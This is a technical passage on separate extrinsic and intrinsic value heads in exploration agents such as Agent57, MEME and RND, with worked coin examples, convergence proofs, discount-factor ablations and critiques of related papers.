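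Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained Never Give Up on this task for 150 million frames, using either its original network or separate networks for the two rewards. They varied the largest β in the family and recorded how often the β = 0 policy and the most exploratory policy collected the coin. With one network, the β = 0 policy had more trouble collecting the coin as the bonus grew, even though its own reward contained no bonus. With two networks, the size of the bonus affected this policy far less.

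A rough calculation shows why using one network is difficult. Suppose the coin is ten steps away and γ = 0.997. For the score-only policy, moving towards the coin is worth about 0.973 and moving away about 0.967, a difference of 0.006. If every new square earns a bonus of 1, the most exploratory policy, with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, can expect a return of up to about 26. The same network has to output both sets of values. A 1% error in the larger value is 0.26, more than 40 times the difference that should guide the agent to the coin. Compressing large values narrows this gap but does not remove it.

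With separate networks, Q_E's targets contain only the coin reward and not the large novelty values, so the targets always lie between 0 and 1. For the score-only policy, the agent also multiplies Q_I by β = 0, so errors in the novelty estimate cannot affect which action it chooses.

The difference in scale matters, but so does the conflict between the policies. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that the problem would not occur if the episode continued after the agent took the coin, because both policies could then start by collecting it. The two-network agent also has about twice as many weights, which might explain part of the improvement. The paper does not compare it with a single network of that size.

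### Surround and the ten-game set

Surround, an Atari game, has the same structure as the random coin task. The agent steers a snake and tries to surround its opponent's snake. Succeeding earns a reward but returns the game to its starting position, while wandering keeps leading to new situations. Never Give Up played at about the level of a random policy, which scores −10. Splitting the value network raised the score to 9.77, close to the maximum of 10.

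Surround was one of ten Atari games that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues picked because they are hard to explore or require long-term planning. They measured performance on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the average human, and capped each game at 100% so that a very high score in one game could not offset a failure in another. Agent57 reached 100% on the set. With one value network instead of two, its score dropped by more than 20%.

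The final scores in the paper's appendix show where the losses came from. In the table, "split only" means Never Give Up with two networks, and "bandit only" means Never Give Up with one network and Agent57's method of choosing between policies.

| Game | Split only | Bandit only | Agent57 | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surround | 9.8 | −7.6 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Pitfall! | 15,195 | 2,980 | 18,756 | 6,464 |
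| Private Eye | 63,953 | 43,823 | 79,716 | 69,571 |
| Skiing | −19,818 | −4,052 | −4,203 | −4,337 |

The bandit-only agent's capped final scores average about 81% over all ten games, so the drop is slightly smaller than the paper reports. Surround accounts for nearly half of the drop, and Pitfall! and Private Eye for most of the rest. The split therefore made a very large difference in a few games but changed the capped score little in most of the others.

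Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues say that the split did not reduce performance on any of the ten games. But on Private Eye, the split-only agent averaged about 64,000 points, and the Never Give Up paper reported 100,000 with one network. The gap may be noise, because the game has a few rewards of around 30,000 points each and the results varied widely between runs.

Splitting the value network did not improve performance on Skiing. The game gives its reward only at the end, as a penalty for the time taken, with five seconds added for every missed gate. An agent needs a very long planning horizon to connect an early missed gate with that penalty, and Never Give Up's highest discount factor, 0.997, was too low.

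### A bandit that counts only the score

Never Give Up collects data evenly across its policies, regardless of how useful they are. Agent57 treats the choice of policy as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, which means learning by trial which of several options, called arms, gives the most reward. Its 32 arms are the pairs (β_j, γ_j). Eight of them have β at or very near zero and discount factors from 0.9999 down to 0.997, so Agent57 can also try to select the best planning horizon for a game.

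At the start of each episode, the bandit chooses an arm, and the agent follows that policy until the episode ends. The bandit then records the undiscounted extrinsic return, which is the total game score. The novelty collected during the episode does not count. Half the time the bandit picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the highest value of

(average recent return of arm j) + 1/√n_j,

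where n_j is the number of recent episodes in which it chose that arm. The second term favours arms with little recent data, but it is at most 1 for any arm in the recent record, so in games with scores in the thousands most of the variety comes from the random choices. "Recent" means the last 160 episodes according to the paper's text, and the last 90 according to its table of hyperparameters. A limited window is necessary because the policies keep changing, which makes old scores misleading. Each of the 256 programs runs its own bandit, since the best arm may depend on how randomly that program acts.

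If the β = 0 policy has recently averaged 2,500 points and the β = 0.3 policy 6,600, the bandit will favour the second policy because it scores more, even though that policy still maximises a mixture of score and novelty within each episode.

The same method selects the policy for evaluation. A separate program keeps a longer record of 3,600 episodes and reports the results of the arm with the highest average score. Agent57's reported results can come from a policy with any β, while Never Give Up's headline results always come from β = 0. On the game H.E.R.O., the bandit generally chose a high β and a low discount factor throughout training. On Gravitar and Beam Rider, it chose exploratory policies at first and later chose ones with less novelty seeking and longer horizons. On Skiing, it quickly settled on a high discount factor.

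The bandit also helps without a novelty bonus. Adding it to R2D2, where it chose only the discount factor, raised the capped score on the ten-game set by close to 20%. The gain was smaller when it was added to Never Give Up with two networks. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues think the benefits of the bandit and the separate networks partly overlap, because the bandit can choose a smaller β when the bonus is much larger than the score.

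With both changes and a longer training window for the recurrent memory, Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, compared with 51 for Never Give Up and 52 for R2D2. MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, had higher average and median scores than Agent57 but beat the benchmark on only 51 games. Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, which is about 41 years of play at 60 frames per second.

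### MEME and later agents

In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) aimed to reduce the amount of play needed for training. Their agent, MEME, beat the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames, about 75 days of play. It kept Never Give Up's bonus, along with a family of policies that includes β = 0 and a bandit that learns from the extrinsic return. MEME reduced the family from 32 policies to 16 and the largest β from 0.3 to 0.1.

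MEME partly reversed Agent57's split. The two estimates now share the convolutional layers and the recurrent memory, and only the final layers remain separate. Two complete networks are expensive, and they cannot share basic visual features that both would find useful. MEME therefore has two value heads on a common body, as RND does, but it trains them differently. Agent57 compares each estimate with the return for its own reward. MEME compares only the weighted sum with the return G on the mixture:

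loss = ½ (Q_E + βQ_I − G)².

Suppose the true score value is 1, the true novelty value is 10 and β = 0.1, so G = 2. Heads that output 1 and 10 have zero loss, but so do heads that output 0 and 20, or 2 and 0, so the loss does not determine how the total is divided between the heads. Kapturowski and colleagues acknowledge that the two parts no longer have "a strict semantic meaning". They accepted this because the agent acts on the total, and the combined loss made learning more efficient on most of their eight test games.

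The one exception is the policy with β = 0, where the novelty head drops out of the sum and Q_E has to match the extrinsic return by itself. But MEME's heads have a separate set of outputs for each of the 16 policies, so a correct Q_E for β = 0 does not guarantee a correct Q_E for the others.

MEME also brought back a policy head. The greedy action of a Q-network can flip back and forth as small updates change which value is highest. To smooth out these changes, Kapturowski and colleagues trained the policy head to imitate the Q-network's greedy actions, and the agent acts on this head instead of directly on the Q-values. Like RND's actor, the head outputs action probabilities, but it learns by copying the greedy policy, whereas RND's actor learns from advantages.

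Agent57 updates only the policy that collected a sequence, while MEME updates all 16 policies on every sequence and gives extra weight to the one that collected it. Never Give Up had done slightly worse with shared data. MEME has safeguards that its predecessors lacked, including rescaling each policy's errors so that policies with large values do not dominate training, and limiting how far value estimates can drift between updates.

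Kapturowski and colleagues then tested whether MEME still needed two heads. They replaced them with a single head that estimates Q_E + βQ_I directly, still with 16 sets of outputs, and got similar results. They concluded that separate heads were no longer important in an agent with so many other measures to stabilise learning. This fits the results on Surround, where Never Give Up failed with one network but MEME scored 9.8.

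MEME trained on far fewer frames than Agent57 but reached a lower median score across the 57 games, at 1,185% of the human level after 1 billion frames against 1,933% after 90 billion. It did better than Agent57 on several hard exploration games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 12,437 points against 8,666.

*Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) builds on MEME and varies its bonus. One of its agents replaces Never Give Up's bonus with a new one, RECODE, and leaves the rest of MEME unchanged. Another also changes how the agent learns the representation it uses to compute novelty. The first agent therefore keeps MEME's combined loss, and its intrinsic head need not estimate future novelty.

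## Which policy each value head evaluates

In RND and Agent57, the extrinsic value head estimates how much task reward the agent will collect if it keeps following the mixture policy, not how much an agent could collect by pursuing the task alone. The two can differ widely, because a policy trained on novelty as well as score may skip rewards it could easily reach.

The training targets determine which of the two quantities a head learns. RND fits V_E to returns from its rollouts, and the mixture policy produced those rollouts. Agent57 learns from replayed data, but its target for Q_E uses the next action that is greedy for the weighted sum Q_E + βQ_I. In both agents the head estimates a single reward under a policy trained on two, which makes it a *shared-policy head*. The alternative is an *own-greedy head*, which estimates its reward on the assumption that every later action will maximise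 that reward alone. (MEME's combined loss guarantees neither, since it constrains only the total.)

The mixture policy differs slightly between the two agents. RND's actor samples its actions from the probabilities it outputs, so V_E accounts for the reward lost to unlucky draws. Agent57's data-collecting programs also take random actions, but its heads estimate the value of the greedy policy, which takes none.

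### Why the heads add up

For one fixed policy π and one discount factor γ, the value of the mixture is the weighted sum of the two heads' values:

V_mix(s) = E_π[ Σ γᵗ(r_E,t + βr_I,t) | s₀ = s ]

= E_π[ Σ γᵗr_E,t | s₀ = s ] + β E_π[ Σ γᵗr_I,t | s₀ = s ]

= V_E(s) + βV_I(s).

The middle line holds because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even if the two rewards tend to arrive together. Burda and colleagues rely on this when they fit two value heads and add their outputs. The same is true of action values, so Q_mix = Q_E + βQ_I. Both expectations must be taken under the same policy π.

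The weight β is not part of V_I, so changing it does not change what either head has to predict. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that this lets a designer evaluate a trained policy under any combination of weights. The result is the value of the old policy under the new weights. An agent trained with those weights might behave differently and do better.

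### An example with a coin

In an example invented for this report, an agent starts in state s₀ and has two actions, Coin and Roam. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Extrinsic reward | Intrinsic reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | Coin | 1 | 0 | the episode ends |
| s₀ | Roam | 0 | 1 | the agent moves to s₁ |
| s₁ | Coin | 1 | 0 | the episode ends |
| s₁ | Roam | 0 | 1 | the episode ends |

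The best policy for the task takes the coin at once and has a value of 1. Waiting until s₁ reduces this to 0.9. The best policy for the mixture depends on β, and accurate shared-policy heads depend on it too:

| β | Best policy for the mixture | V_E(s₀) | V_I(s₀) | V_E + βV_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Roam, then Coin | 0.9 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | Roam, then Roam | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

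With β = 2, V_E(s₀) is 0 even though a coin is available in both states. The estimate is correct because this policy will never take a coin. Anyone who read it as a measure of the reward available in the task would conclude that there was none.

The last row also shows the limits of reweighting. Combining its heads with a novelty weight of 0.08 gives 0 + 0.08 × 1.9 = 0.152. A policy that always roams would earn this much under the new weight, while the best policy for that weight earns 1.

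Agent57 estimates a value for each action, which gives some information about actions the mixture policy wouldn't choose. Even with β = 2, Q_E(s₀, Coin) is 1, because taking the coin ends the episode before the policy can act again. But Q_E(s₀, Roam) is 0 rather than 0.9, because the policy would roam again in s₁. An action value covers only one departure from the policy, which chooses every later action. A coin that takes two deliberate steps to reach could therefore have no effect on any extrinsic value in s₀.

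In Agent57, only the policy with β = 0 has extrinsic values that depend on the task alone. Its reward mixture is just the task reward, so a shared-policy head and an own-greedy head have the same target. For every other policy in the family, Q_E estimates the score of an agent that also seeks novelty.

### Agent57's proof, line by line

The identity above concerns a fixed policy, but a Q-learning agent's policy changes as its estimates change. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues prove in an appendix that two separately updated value functions lead to the best policy for the mixture. Their proof uses *value iteration*, an idealised method that updates every state and action at once and computes expectations exactly.

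Let P^π Q stand for the expected value of Q one step later, when the environment determines the next state and π picks the next action. Each round first chooses the greedy policy for the total,

π = argmax_a [ Q_E + βQ_I ],

and then updates both value functions with that policy:

Q_E^new = r_E + γP^π Q_E

Q_I^new = r_I + γP^π Q_I.

The rest of the proof follows the total, Q = Q_E + βQ_I, through one round. By definition, the new total is

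Q^new = Q_E^new + βQ_I^new.

Substituting the two updates gives

Q^new = r_E + γP^π Q_E + β( r_I + γP^π Q_I ).

P^π takes an average, and a weighted sum of averages is the average of the weighted sum. The terms therefore combine:

Q^new = ( r_E + βr_I ) + γP^π( Q_E + βQ_I ).

The first bracket is the mixture reward r, and the second is the old total:

Q^new = r + γP^π Q.

Since π is greedy for Q, this is an ordinary round of value iteration for a single reward, r. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ, so the total converges to the optimal value of the mixture from any starting point.

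In the coin example with β = 0.08, suppose all values start at zero. After one round, Coin has an extrinsic value of 1 in both states and Roam has an intrinsic value of 1. Their totals are 1 and 0.08, so the greedy policy chooses Coin in both states. In the second round, the agent updates its values for Roam in s₀ using Coin as the next action. Q_E(s₀, Roam) becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and Q_I(s₀, Roam) becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. The total is 0.9 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.98, which is the true mixture value of roaming first and is less than the total of 1 for Coin.

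### What the proof assumes

Combining the terms requires both updates to use the same policy and discount factor. Agent57 meets both conditions within each of its 32 policies. RND's heads share a policy but use different discount factors, so their sum is not the value of any mixture of the two rewards under a single discount factor.

The proof also assumes exact updates, which a neural network trained on samples cannot provide. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues say in the main text that the equivalence holds for simple gradient descent, but the appendix proves it only for exact iteration. Two networks that make different errors can add up to a different value than a single network would output, and Agent57's gains on games such as Surround depend on this difference.

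The proof also assumes that r_I is a fixed function of the state and action, whereas Agent57's bonus depends on what the agent has already seen in the episode and in its lifetime. The agent's recurrent memory helps with the dependence on the episode, but the dependence on its lifetime makes the optimal value change slowly during training.

The proof extends to Retrace, the off-policy method that Agent57 uses, because the factors that shorten the sum of errors depend only on the behaviour and target policies, not on the rewards, and so are the same for both heads. A third version of the proof covers compressed values but requires the agent to undo the compression before adding the two heads' values. The agent in the main experiments skips that step, so none of the three proofs applies to it exactly.

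All three versions prove that the total converges but leave open whether each part does. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues address that question for sampled, tabular Q-learning in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. They want to explain an agent's choices by comparing its values for each type of reward, so they need each part to be accurate. The parts have no fixed target while the greedy action is still changing, but the paper proves that after a finite number of updates the process starts to shrink errors. Each part then converges to its own reward's value under the optimal policy for the total reward.

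When two actions tie exactly, agents with equally good mixture policies can have quite different extrinsic and intrinsic values, depending on how they break the tie. With β = 1 in the coin example, Coin and Roam both have a total value of 1 in s₁. The total value of s₀ is 1.9 whichever the agent chooses, but V_E(s₀) is 0.9 if it chooses Coin and 0 if it chooses Roam.

### When each head has its own best policy

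Suppose the two heads in the coin example are own-greedy instead, again with β = 0.08. The extrinsic head estimates that roaming first is worth 0.9, because an agent that cared only about the score would take the coin in s₁. The intrinsic head estimates 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, because an agent that cared only about novelty would roam again. The total for Roam is

0.9 + 0.08 × 1.9 = 1.052,

which is more than the 1 for Coin. The agent roams, takes the coin in s₁ and earns a mixture return of 0.98. The total was too high because it counted both the coin and the second novelty reward in s₁, although the agent can take only one of them.

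Perfect learning does not prevent this mistake, since each head already gives the exact value of the quantity it is trained to estimate. The agent makes the mistake for any β between about 0.053 and 0.1. With β = 2, it correctly chooses Roam but values s₀ at 4.7 instead of 3.8.

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace the error to the order of two operations. They study agents built from several "advisors", each of which learns values for its own reward, and an aggregator that acts on the weighted sum. With own-greedy advisors, the target contains a sum of maxima, whereas the correct target contains the maximum of a sum:

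max_a Q_E(s′, a) + β max_a Q_I(s′, a) ≥ max_a [ Q_E(s′, a) + βQ_I(s′, a) ].

The two sides are equal when one action is best for both rewards. When the best actions differ, the left side is too large, so an own-greedy agent overvalues states where its rewards conflict.

When each head evaluates its own greedy policy, the agent can get stuck doing nothing useful. Suppose s₁ has a third action, Wait, which gives no reward and leaves the agent where it is, and let β = 0.5. The own-greedy heads value s₁ at 1 for the coin and 1 for novelty, so waiting has a total of 0.9 × (1 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.35. Taking the coin has a total of 1, and roaming has 0.5. The agent therefore waits, faces the same choice again, and waits forever without receiving any reward. Laroche and colleagues call a state like this an *attractor*. Random actions would eventually move the agent out of s₁, but they would not correct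 the estimates that make it prefer waiting.

An agent with shared-policy heads does not have this problem. Laroche and colleagues call the shared-policy approach "empathic" and the own-greedy one "egocentric". They prove that shared-policy advisors reach the optimal policy for the whole reward if every advisor sees the full state. The proof for Agent57, published three years later, has essentially the same steps.

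### Q-decomposition and Hybrid Reward Architecture

The distinction predates these agents. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent made of simpler subagents, each with its own reward. The subagents send their Q-values to an arbitrator, which takes the action with the largest summed Q-value. The agent reaches a globally optimal policy if every subagent learns by Sarsa, but a suboptimal one if they all use ordinary Q-learning.

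Sarsa resembles Q-learning, but its target uses the next action the agent actually takes. In Q-decomposition, the arbitrator chooses that action, so each subagent learns the value of the arbitrator's policy. A subagent that used Q-learning would instead learn values that assume it chooses every later action itself.

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) splits a task's reward into many parts, gives each part its own head and trains the heads by separate Q-learning. van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that the sum of the resulting values differs from the optimal value function, and that acting on it does not generally produce an optimal policy. They gave up the guarantee of optimality to make the values easier to learn. In a task where the agent collects fruit, for example, the value of one piece depends only on where the agent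 and that piece are, whereas the optimal value of the whole task depends on every piece.

Laroche and colleagues found some support for this trade-off. They trained small networks to predict values on a 5 × 5 grid with five pieces of fruit, giving each network the correct values for 1,000 states. If the predictions were perfect, acting on the true optimal values would collect the fruit much faster than acting on the own-greedy values. But the networks learned the own-greedy values more easily from only 1,000 states. Giving each piece of fruit a separate output made training even faster.

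In HRA's best-known result, on Ms. Pac-Man, each head estimated the value of moving completely at random, rather than of acting greedily on its own estimates. The agent scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for a human and 6,673 for the best earlier agent under the same starting conditions. It also had a lot of help, including the extracted positions of all objects and a separate head for each one. Random-policy heads also worked best for HRA in a smaller fruit-collecting task.

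Random-policy heads avoid the double counting, because all of them evaluate the same policy and the additive identity holds. But they evaluate the wrong policy, since the agent does not intend to move at random. In the coin example, a random agent in s₁ has an expected return of 0.5 from each reward, so roaming first has a total value of 0.45 + 1.45β. The agent then takes the coin immediately for any β up to about 0.38, although roaming first is better from 0.1 upwards. Random-policy estimates are too pessimistic, whereas own-greedy estimates are too optimistic. In Ms. Pac-Man, this pessimism made the values for avoiding ghosts outweigh all the others when few pellets remained, and the agent had trouble finishing levels. Van Seijen and colleagues had to rescale the heads to correct this.

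Laroche and colleagues compared all three kinds of head on Pac-Boy, a simplified game in which each fruit is worth 1 point and touching either of two ghosts loses 10 points. With γ = 0.9, the own-greedy agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close, as the theory of attractors predicts. It scored barely better than a simple linear Q-learner. The random-policy agent did better but rarely ate all the fruit. The shared-policy agent was close to optimal, even though its heads received only part of the state, so the convergence proof did not apply.

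Lowering γ to 0.4 made the own-greedy agent nearly optimal as well, because distant fruits then count for so little that the agent heads for the nearest one. Such a low discount factor is of little use in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are too far apart. It also made the Pac-Boy agent sensitive to noise. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the shared-policy agent outperformed the low-γ agent even when the shared-policy agent's noise had 100 times the variance.

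In a grid world built by Juozapaitis and colleagues, own-greedy heads produced bad actions and gave wrong information about the agent. The grid contains gold worth 10 points and a treasure worth 15, and taking the treasure ends the episode. The own-greedy agent reached the square directly below the treasure and then walked into a wall until time ran out. The gold head predicted that the agent could still collect the gold after bumping into the wall, and the treasure head predicted that it could still collect the treasure. Going up would have ended the episode and forfeited the gold. An agent could have collected either reward from there, but this one collected neither. Shared-policy heads learned the optimal policy in the same world, and their values were close to the exact ones, which the team could compute because the grid was small.

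The correction changes only one term in the target. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) gives the HRA loss beside that of RD², an agent from 2020. Both agents have one value function per reward, but HRA's target uses the best next action for each reward separately, while RD²'s target uses the best next action for the sum of the rewards. Neither a network diagram nor the number of heads shows which target an agent uses.

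A design's name doesn't reliably indicate which policy its heads evaluate, either. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) takes its architecture from HRA, with a value branch and an advantage for every component of a robot's reward. But it trains with PPO, whose critics normally learn from the current policy's returns, so its branches should all evaluate that shared policy, as RND's heads do. In the original HRA, each head evaluates its own greedy policy.

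### A bonus that depends only on the state

The value of the mixture is the task value plus a novelty value, but this additive identity does not imply that the bonus leaves the best policy for the task unchanged. Malomgré and Simoens (2025), in *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, mistakenly claim that any bonus that depends only on the state leaves that policy unchanged. Their own bonus rewards an agent for reaching states that resemble those in an expert's demonstrations.

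Their proof begins correctly. For any policy π, the total value is V_env^π + V_int^π, where "env" refers to the task reward and "int" to the bonus. The difference between two policies is therefore

V_total^π₁ − V_total^π₂ = ( V_env^π₁ − V_env^π₂ ) + ( V_int^π₁ − V_int^π₂ ).

Malomgré and Simoens introduce this equation by stating that the difference is the same with and without the bonus, which would require the last bracket to be zero. They argue that V_int cannot affect the ranking of policies because it depends only on which states the policy visits and the bonus does not depend on the action. But the policy determines which states the agent visits, so V_int generally differs from one policy to another. Even if the bonus does not depend on the current action, that action can affect later bonuses through the states it leads to.

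A small change to the coin example gives a counterexample. Instead of intrinsic rewards for roaming, the agent gets a bonus of 0.5 for being in s₁, whatever it does there. Taking the coin in s₀ is still worth 1, but roaming and then taking the coin is worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.5) = 1.35, so the best policy has changed. The second policy is worth 0.1 less than the first in task reward but 0.45 more in bonus.

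The next part of the same appendix contains another counterexample, although Malomgré and Simoens use it to make a different point. It has six states in a row. The first three pay a bonus of 1 per visit, and the last pays a bonus of 1 and a task reward of 10, then ends the episode. They warn that an agent may get stuck among the early states and fail to discover the large reward. But with γ = 0.99, the discount factor in their experiments, staying there is optimal for the combined reward. An agent that moves back and forth among the first three states forever collects 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while one that goes straight to the end collects about 13.4. Even an agent that knew where the large reward was would stay among the early states, so better exploration would not solve the problem.

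Malomgré and Simoens attribute their result to a classic theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell from 1999, but that theorem concerns a narrower kind of bonus. van Seijen and colleagues state the condition correctly: the bonus has to be *potential-based*. Such a bonus assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and pays the discounted change in it,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode, the terms in the discounted shaping rewards cancel in pairs. If Φ is zero when the episode ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy. The last bracket in the equation above is then zero, and the ranking of policies does not change. With Φ(s₁) = 0.5 and Φ(s₀) = 0, the agent in the coin example gains 0.45 when it enters s₁ and loses 0.5 when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.45, and roaming no longer has an advantage.

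The bonuses in RND and Agent57 reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states but never penalize it for leaving them, so the best policy for the combined novelty and task reward can differ from the best policy for the task reward alone.

Malomgré and Simoens also let the weight of their bonus decay during training, and this part of their argument is sound. Once the weight reaches zero, the policy maximises only the task reward, even if the bonus depended on more than the state. A shared-policy V_E then estimates the score of a policy that now trains on the task reward alone, although that score will still be below the best possible if the policy has not learned to reach the reward.

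## Different discounts and episode boundaries for the two rewards

RND needs a second value head because it discounts the extrinsic and intrinsic returns differently (γ_E = 0.999 and γ_I = 0.99) and because only the extrinsic return stops at "game over".

The reason is visible in the temporal-difference targets. Let d be 1 if a step ends the game and 0 otherwise:

target for V_E = r_E + γ_E(1 − d)V_E(s′)

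target for V_I = r_I + γ_I V_I(s′)

After a game over, s′ is the start of the next game. Suppose a single head estimates the total V_E + V_I and outputs 1 for s′. If that value is all future score, it should contribute 0.999 to the target, or 0 if the game has just ended. If it is all future novelty, it should contribute 0.99 in both cases. The target therefore can't be computed from the total alone, because it depends on how much of the total is score.

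A single head could still learn from complete returns if the agent discounted each reward separately before adding them. RND's 128-step rollouts are too short to give complete returns, because with γ_E = 0.999 a reward just past the end of a rollout keeps 88% of its weight in the return from the first step.

### Why novelty continues past "game over" and score does not

Burda and colleagues argue that the intrinsic return should cover every new state the agent could still find, whether in this game or a later one. They imagine a player, Alice, who tries a difficult manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. She will probably die, but then she only has to replay an opening she already knows. If her return dropped to zero at game over, she might be too cautious to try.

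Suppose the manoeuvre succeeds 20% of the time and leads to a room worth 5 in future novelty. Staying safe is worth 2, and the start of a new game is worth 1.5. If the return stops at game over, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the agent stays safe. If the return continues, the attempt is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.2, so the agent attempts the manoeuvre.

Burda and colleagues also cite an earlier argument that an episodic bonus can leak information about the task. An agent that loses all future novelty reward when it dies has a reason to stay alive, which helps the score in many games. An experiment meant to test curiosity alone would then partly measure the effect of this incentive to survive.

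A non-episodic extrinsic return would create a different problem, because an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. Suppose the first reward takes 100 steps to reach and dying takes another 20. With γ_E = 0.999 and a return that continues past game over, the cycle is worth about 8.0, while playing on and collecting another reward every 300 steps is worth about 3.5. If the return stops at game over, dying after the first reward is worth only 0.9, so playing on is better. Burda and colleagues argue that an agent could exploit a non-episodic extrinsic return this way, but they did not train one to test it.

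The agent would gain little from the same cycle under RND's fading bonus, but could benefit from it under Never Give Up's bonus, which is partly restored at the start of every game. A non-episodic intrinsic return is therefore reasonable for RND's bonus but not necessarily for others.

### What the ablations found

Burda and colleagues first tested the episode boundary on Montezuma's Revenge with agents that received only the novelty bonus. Agents with a non-episodic return found more rooms and scored higher than agents with an episodic one. Raising γ_I from 0.99 to 0.999 increased the number of rooms further. One run at this setting found 21 rooms, and four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700 without receiving the score as a reward.

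The benefit of a non-episodic bonus was smaller once the agent also trained on the score. With both discount factors at 0.99, the agent still found more rooms with a non-episodic bonus than with an episodic one, but the mean score was about the same. Both agents had two value heads, so the comparison isolates the effect of the episode boundary. Burda and colleagues think the gap narrowed because the extrinsic reward preserves useful behaviour that an agent trained only on the bonus would drop.

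They then varied the discount factors, keeping the non-episodic bonus:

| γ_E | γ_I | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | starting point |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | much better |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | worse than with γ_I = 0.99 |

A longer horizon for the score makes sense in a game whose rewards are hundreds of steps apart. A reward 300 steps away keeps 74% of its weight with γ = 0.999 but only 5% with γ = 0.99. Earlier agents that learned Montezuma's Revenge from expert demonstrations also needed a high discount factor.

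The harm from raising γ_I is harder to explain, since the same change helped agents trained on novelty alone. Burda and colleagues note the conflict but do not resolve it. Competition between the rewards may be the cause, because a longer novelty horizon lets distant unexplored rooms outweigh distant keys, which cannot happen when the agent has no score to pursue. The normalisation complicates this explanation, because a higher γ_I increases intrinsic returns, and the agent then divides each bonus by a larger number.

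The size of these effects is uncertain because this experiment's average changed markedly in the ten-seed rerun. The higher γ_E has some indirect support, since agents with recurrent memory did worse than agents without it at γ_E = 0.99, but better at 0.999 for every number of parallel games tested.

### A preference that reverses

With γ_E = 0.999 and γ_I = 0.99, whether the agent prefers score or novelty depends on how far away they are. In a made-up example, an agent can collect either an extrinsic reward of 1 or an intrinsic reward of 1.2 after the same delay. Both numbers include the mixture weights.

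| Steps until the reward | Value of the score | Value of the novelty | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.439 | score |
| 50 | 0.951 | 0.726 | score |
| 20 | 0.980 | 0.981 | novelty, barely |
| 10 | 0.990 | 1.085 | novelty |

The preference reverses at about 20 steps, although the agent has learned nothing new and neither reward has changed. With a common discount factor, both values would shrink in the same proportion and the novelty would have the higher value at every distance.

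Now suppose the two rewards lie beyond a fork at the end of a 90-step corridor, with a coin 10 steps to the left and an unexplored room 10 steps to the right. At the entrance, the best plan is to turn left at the fork, which is worth 0.905, but once the agent reaches the fork, turning right is worth more, so a trained actor turns right.

RND's heads are shared-policy heads, so accurate estimates at the entrance already reflect the right turn. V_E is 0 there, and the weighted novelty value is 0.439. If a side door at the entrance also gives an immediate extrinsic reward of 0.5, the agent takes it, since 0.5 is more than 0.439. By the agent's own discounts at the entrance, going for the coin would have been better than either the side door or the right turn, but the agent cannot rely on its later choices to carry out that plan.

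Agent57 avoids this particular reversal, because both of its networks use the same discount factor within each policy.

### What the actor's update leaves out

The reversal depends on a shortcut that most policy-gradient methods take. Nota and Thomas (2019) explain in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the true gradient of the discounted return from the start of an episode multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. The usual update drops this factor, and so does RND's, since it weights every transition in a batch equally.

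With a single discount factor, the missing γᵗ scales all the advantages at a given step alike, so it does not change which action the update favours there, but with two discount factors it does. At the fork, after 90 steps, the missing factors are 0.914 for the score and 0.405 for novelty, so dropping them more than doubles novelty's relative weight. Including them would restore the values of 0.905 and 0.439, and the agent would turn left, as planned.

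RND's actor update therefore treats every state as a new starting point, rather than following the gradient of discounted score plus discounted novelty measured from the start of the game.

The actor might still have one objective in a looser sense. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) shows that the usual update approximates the gradient of the *undiscounted* return, with a bias whose upper bound is proportional to 1 − γ. RND's actor would then roughly optimize the undiscounted weighted sum of score and novelty. But 1 − γ is ten times larger for novelty than for the score, and the result covers a single reward in episodes that end, whereas RND's intrinsic return continues across episodes.

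### Pitis's impossibility result

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that under certain assumptions, a single *Markovian* reward with a single discount factor generally cannot describe the goals of an agent with two time preferences. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action.

Pitis begins with a procrastinator who chooses between work and play every day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever 3.00, and playing once before working forever 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and makes the same plan, so it plays forever, which is the worst of these outcomes.

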